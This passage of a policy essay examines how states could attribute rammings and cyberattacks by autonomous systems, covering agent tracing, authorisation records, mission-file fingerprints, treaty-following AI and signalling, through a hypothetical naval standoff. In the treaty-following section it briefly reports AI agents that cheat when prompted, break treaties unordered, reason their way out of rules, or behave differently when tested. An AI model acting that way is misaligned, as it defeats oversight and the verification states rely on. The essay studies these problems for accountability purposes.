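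Even with a false-match rate of 1.5%, a search of 10,000 conversations active at the time would flag about 150 innocent ones. Nine planted features and a stricter threshold lowered the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent conversations, but the vendor then recovered only 79% of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a shortlist for people to review.

A correct match gives the vendor an account and a log of what the agent's model received, which may include the goal somebody set. B would learn that goal only if the vendor or its government passed it on. The account could belong to a front company, and the log wouldn't show who had instructed that company. The search doesn't show investigators any unrelated conversations, but B would have to tell a foreign company what it was investigating.

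The protocol doesn't work if the operator runs its own model or the vendor helps hide it. A's cyber command could probably arrange either, so tracing is more useful against careless companies and ordinary criminals than against a determined state.

### Authorisation records

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* requires different proof for each of its three findings. Technical attribution needs several independent forensic clues that point to the same state. Operational attribution needs a record of which unit or commander configured the system and switched it on within set limits. Command attribution needs proof that the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and that the commander failed to take reasonable steps against unlawful ones.

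Operational records come closest to showing a system's mandate, but outsiders rarely see them. In 2020 the United States indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya, malware that caused an estimated $10 billion in damage in 2017. Under the framework, that indictment settles technical attribution, but no public document shows who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine.

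To give such records a domestic role, the framework would require a government to notify a committee of its own legislature within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive autonomous cyber systems. The notice would identify the targets and the foreseeable side effects. Because a false written notice is easy to produce, the committee could also question the officials who reviewed the deployment, in private and more than once. Several people would find it harder to keep a false story consistent, though nobody has tested this directly in secret oversight.

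The law is a large obstacle. Of the oversight bodies in the six countries studied, at most the US congressional intelligence committees could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for intelligence operations, not military ones. The British and Australian laws that give committees access to secrets also restrict or bar them from examining operations in progress. A government could also avoid the duty to notify by never making the internal finding that triggers it, so the framework would attach the duty to the authorisation.

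B, unlike A's parliament, would see at most a redacted summary. A stronger version, which goes beyond the framework, would have A publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each mission file before the boat sails. This is a short code computed from the file, and changing a single word of the file would change the code. After a collision, A would show B the file, and B could check that it matched the fingerprint. A would have to disclose orders only for boats that had hit something, and could not edit the file after publishing the fingerprint without B being able to detect the change.

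A could still cheat by writing a harmless file and giving the real order by radio. It could also publish fingerprints of two files for the same voyage and later reveal only the harmless one. The agreement would therefore have to allow only one file per boat per voyage and require a log of every later command and software change. Nayak and colleagues suggest a suitable standard in their scheme for scoring human control. A system gets full marks for auditing only if its operator logs every action and keeps the records, and a body outside the deploying unit can review them.

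### Agents that obey a treaty

Instead of recording A's orders, A and B could limit which orders a boat will carry out. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that follow their state's instructions except where doing so would break a designated treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, the agent would look for provisions that might apply, interpret them and estimate the risk of a breach. It would refuse if the risk were too high. Because software can search very long texts quickly, the treaty could contain separate rules for particular bases or stretches of water.

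The proposal addresses a problem much like B's. An agent that is loyal to its state but indifferent to the law, which Maas and Olasunkanmi call a "henchman", might break a treaty because the breach helps its state, even though nobody ordered it. Outsiders can't easily tell this from an ordered breach and may assume the government ordered it, so even an honest government struggles to make believable promises. Using such agents also lets a dishonest government cheat more easily, because software has no career to protect and is less likely than a person to leak. Experiments also suggest that people can get AI agents to cheat for them without saying exactly what they want.

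If the 500-metre treaty governed A's boats in this way, B would have less need to know A's orders, since a boat should refuse to ram even if A ordered it to. A would give up less secrecy than by opening its files. But B would have to check that the boats at sea run the software A showed it, and that the software obeys the treaty when nobody is testing it. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that both checks are difficult. For example, a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

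A could also deliberately give its own boat false data. If A's systems report that B's ship is 700 metres away when it is really 200, the boat will not detect a problem with moving 200 metres closer.

Maas and Olasunkanmi think such treaties could work even if the law left it unclear whose acts the agents' acts were, because a state whose agents broke the treaty would still pay a political price. They nevertheless want a clear rule. One reason is that a clever agent might reason its way out of the treaty, on the ground that it is neither a state nor part of one. They advise against making agents persons in international law, since that would put a new legal person between the state and the act. They would rather attribute an agent's acts to the state without making the agent a person at all, and see three ways to do it:

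- The agent is completely dependent on the state, because it cannot run without the state's computing power.
- The state has effective control, because it can stop the agent at any moment.
- The state adopts the agent's conduct as its own under Article 11, perhaps in the treaty itself.

A navy's own boat doesn't need the first two if the tool view is right, and an unused off switch probably isn't effective control. On the third, Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open whether a state can adopt conduct before it happens. Their simpler suggestion is a clause attributing to each party the acts of any AI system deployed under its jurisdiction or control. Between A and B, that would settle the case of the boat that rewrites its own rules. It would also cover the private firm's boat, and so go well beyond present law. But, like Article 7, the clause would give B no evidence of A's intent.

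### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use much more powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sinking costs in advance works badly for this purpose because an aggressive state will sink the same costs. It has more to gain than a peaceful state from reassuring its rivals, since it can exploit their trust later.

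The same problem arises in the strait. If A spends 15 million on safety tests, the tests may well make its boats safer, but B can learn little from them about what A wants. B may take A for a careful operator, but A would also gladly spend that much to make its malfunction story believable if it were planning a deniable ramming worth 100 million.

A "reducible cost" is more promising, because the state pays in advance and recovers the money if it keeps its promise. A might deposit 150 million with a neutral bank and lose it if one of its boats rammed a ship that year. If A ordered a ramming worth 100 million, it would then lose money overall, even if nobody could prove the order. But an honest A would also lose its deposit after a real accident. Patell and Guest doubt that such costs could be large enough when the prize is lasting dominance over every rival. A strait is a much smaller prize,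 so the method suits it better.

They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which make the forbidden act difficult or impossible. For the boat, this could be the separate engine cut-off, sealed so that A can't disable it. B would have to confirm that every boat it knew about had the device and that A had no other boats, and the second is much harder. Patell and Guest add that a state's intentions can change with its leaders, which gives B a reason to prefer a deposit or a device to a minister's promise.

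*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how a state can show that it would fight. It proposes that the state commit to a signalling rule before it knows how much it will care about a particular dispute. The rule fixes what the state will visibly do at each level of resolve, but leaves it free to fight or back down.

In the strait example, government A values the strait at either 200 or 100 and is resolved to fight for it only if the value is 200. Suppose B gives way if it believes A is resolved and takes the strait if it believes A is not. An unresolved A would then give up as much as 100 to look resolved, so an ordinary signal has to cost at least 100 to be believable. But if a binding rule lets A raise a flag only when it is resolved, an unresolved A cannot copy the signal, so a flag that costs 1 is enough as long as B can see it.

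The rule can also work in reverse. If there is a 90% chance that A will be resolved, raising the flag when resolved costs A 0.9 on average. Raising it only when unresolved costs 0.1 on average, and A then shows it is willing to fight by doing nothing. Compared with ordinary sunk-cost signals, the commitment lowers the average cost of signalling in the model without changing the probability of war.

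A similar rule could apply to a boat's mandate. A's law might require any boat with permission to touch another ship to broadcast a warning code, so that silence meant the boat had orders to keep away. Sending the code would take almost no effort, but it would still be informative if A could not break the rule. Sawada and colleagues suggest using laws and automated algorithms to bind a government. However, a secret order can violate a law, and B can't see which algorithm A is running. The state in their model also benefits when its adversary learns how resolved it is, whereas A benefits from B's confusion if it wants to be able to deny a ramming.

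### What B could rule out after the ramming

The table shows how the strongest version of each kind of proposal applies to the navy's boat. It omits agent tracing because the boat probably runs its own software at sea.

| What happened | Incident agreement with lights and a fault code | Mission file fixed before sailing, with complete logs | Treaty-following software that B has checked |
|---|---|---|---|
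| A ordered the ramming | Still possible | Ruled out, unless A used a channel outside the logs | Ruled out, unless A bypassed or deceived the software |
| A foresaw and accepted the risk | Still possible | Still possible, unless the file includes the trial results | Still possible |
| The boat misperceived or malfunctioned | Less likely if there was no fault code | The logs should confirm it or rule it out | Still possible |
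| The boat chose a forbidden means | Still possible | The logs should confirm it or rule it out | Ruled out if the software worked |
| An outsider took over | Still possible | Ruled out, unless the outsider had stolen A's passwords or altered the logs | Still possible |

The mission file and logs would help B most, because they could distinguish an ordered act from an unordered one and also distinguish between the possible explanations for an unordered act. The incident agreement doesn't rule out any explanation by itself, but it is by far the easiest to negotiate.

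A collision is hard to interpret when the boat has treaty-following software, because it suggests that something defeated the software or was outside its control. Suppose that of 100 rammings by ordinary boats, A ordered 20, the boat chose a forbidden means in 40, and 40 were malfunctions. If the software prevents nine in ten of the first two kinds, 46 rammings remain, and A ordered 2 of them, so the share A ordered falls from 20% to 4%. But if A can bypass the software whenever it wants a ramming, 64 remain, and A ordered 20 of them, so the share rises to 31%. B therefore has to know whether A can bypass the software to judge whether the software makes an order more or less likely.

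### States that refuse to join

A state that wants deniability may refuse to sign these agreements, or sign them and cheat. CNAS warns that a country that holds back because it trusts an agreement is exposed if its adversary does not hold back, and that democracies are more likely than other states to comply.

Refusing to join an agreement may be evidence that a state plans deniable attacks, depending on how many honest states would also refuse. Suppose that a fifth of states plan such attacks, and that nine in ten of those refuse to join. If 30% of honest states also refuse, a state that stays out has a 43% chance of planning deniable attacks. If the agreement would expose so many military secrets that 80% of honest states refuse, that chance is 22%, barely above the initial 20%.

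A refusal is therefore most informative when an honest state would give up little by joining. That favours a narrow agreement, perhaps limited to patrol boats in the strait, with A opening a mission file only after a collision. An agreement on cyber operations would be harder to design, since CNAS sees no clearly shared interest there among the United States, China and Russia, and some countries want to avoid limits on their operations. In 1972, by contrast, the two superpowers were bitter rivals but shared an interest in avoiding an accidental war.

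B can learn more from a refusal to open a file if A has joined the agreement. By signing, A has accepted some loss of secrecy in general, so it has fewer innocent reasons to refuse in a particular case. If A would withhold the file after 80% of ordered rammings but only 10% of others, B's 20% estimate that A ordered the ramming would rise to 67% after a refusal.
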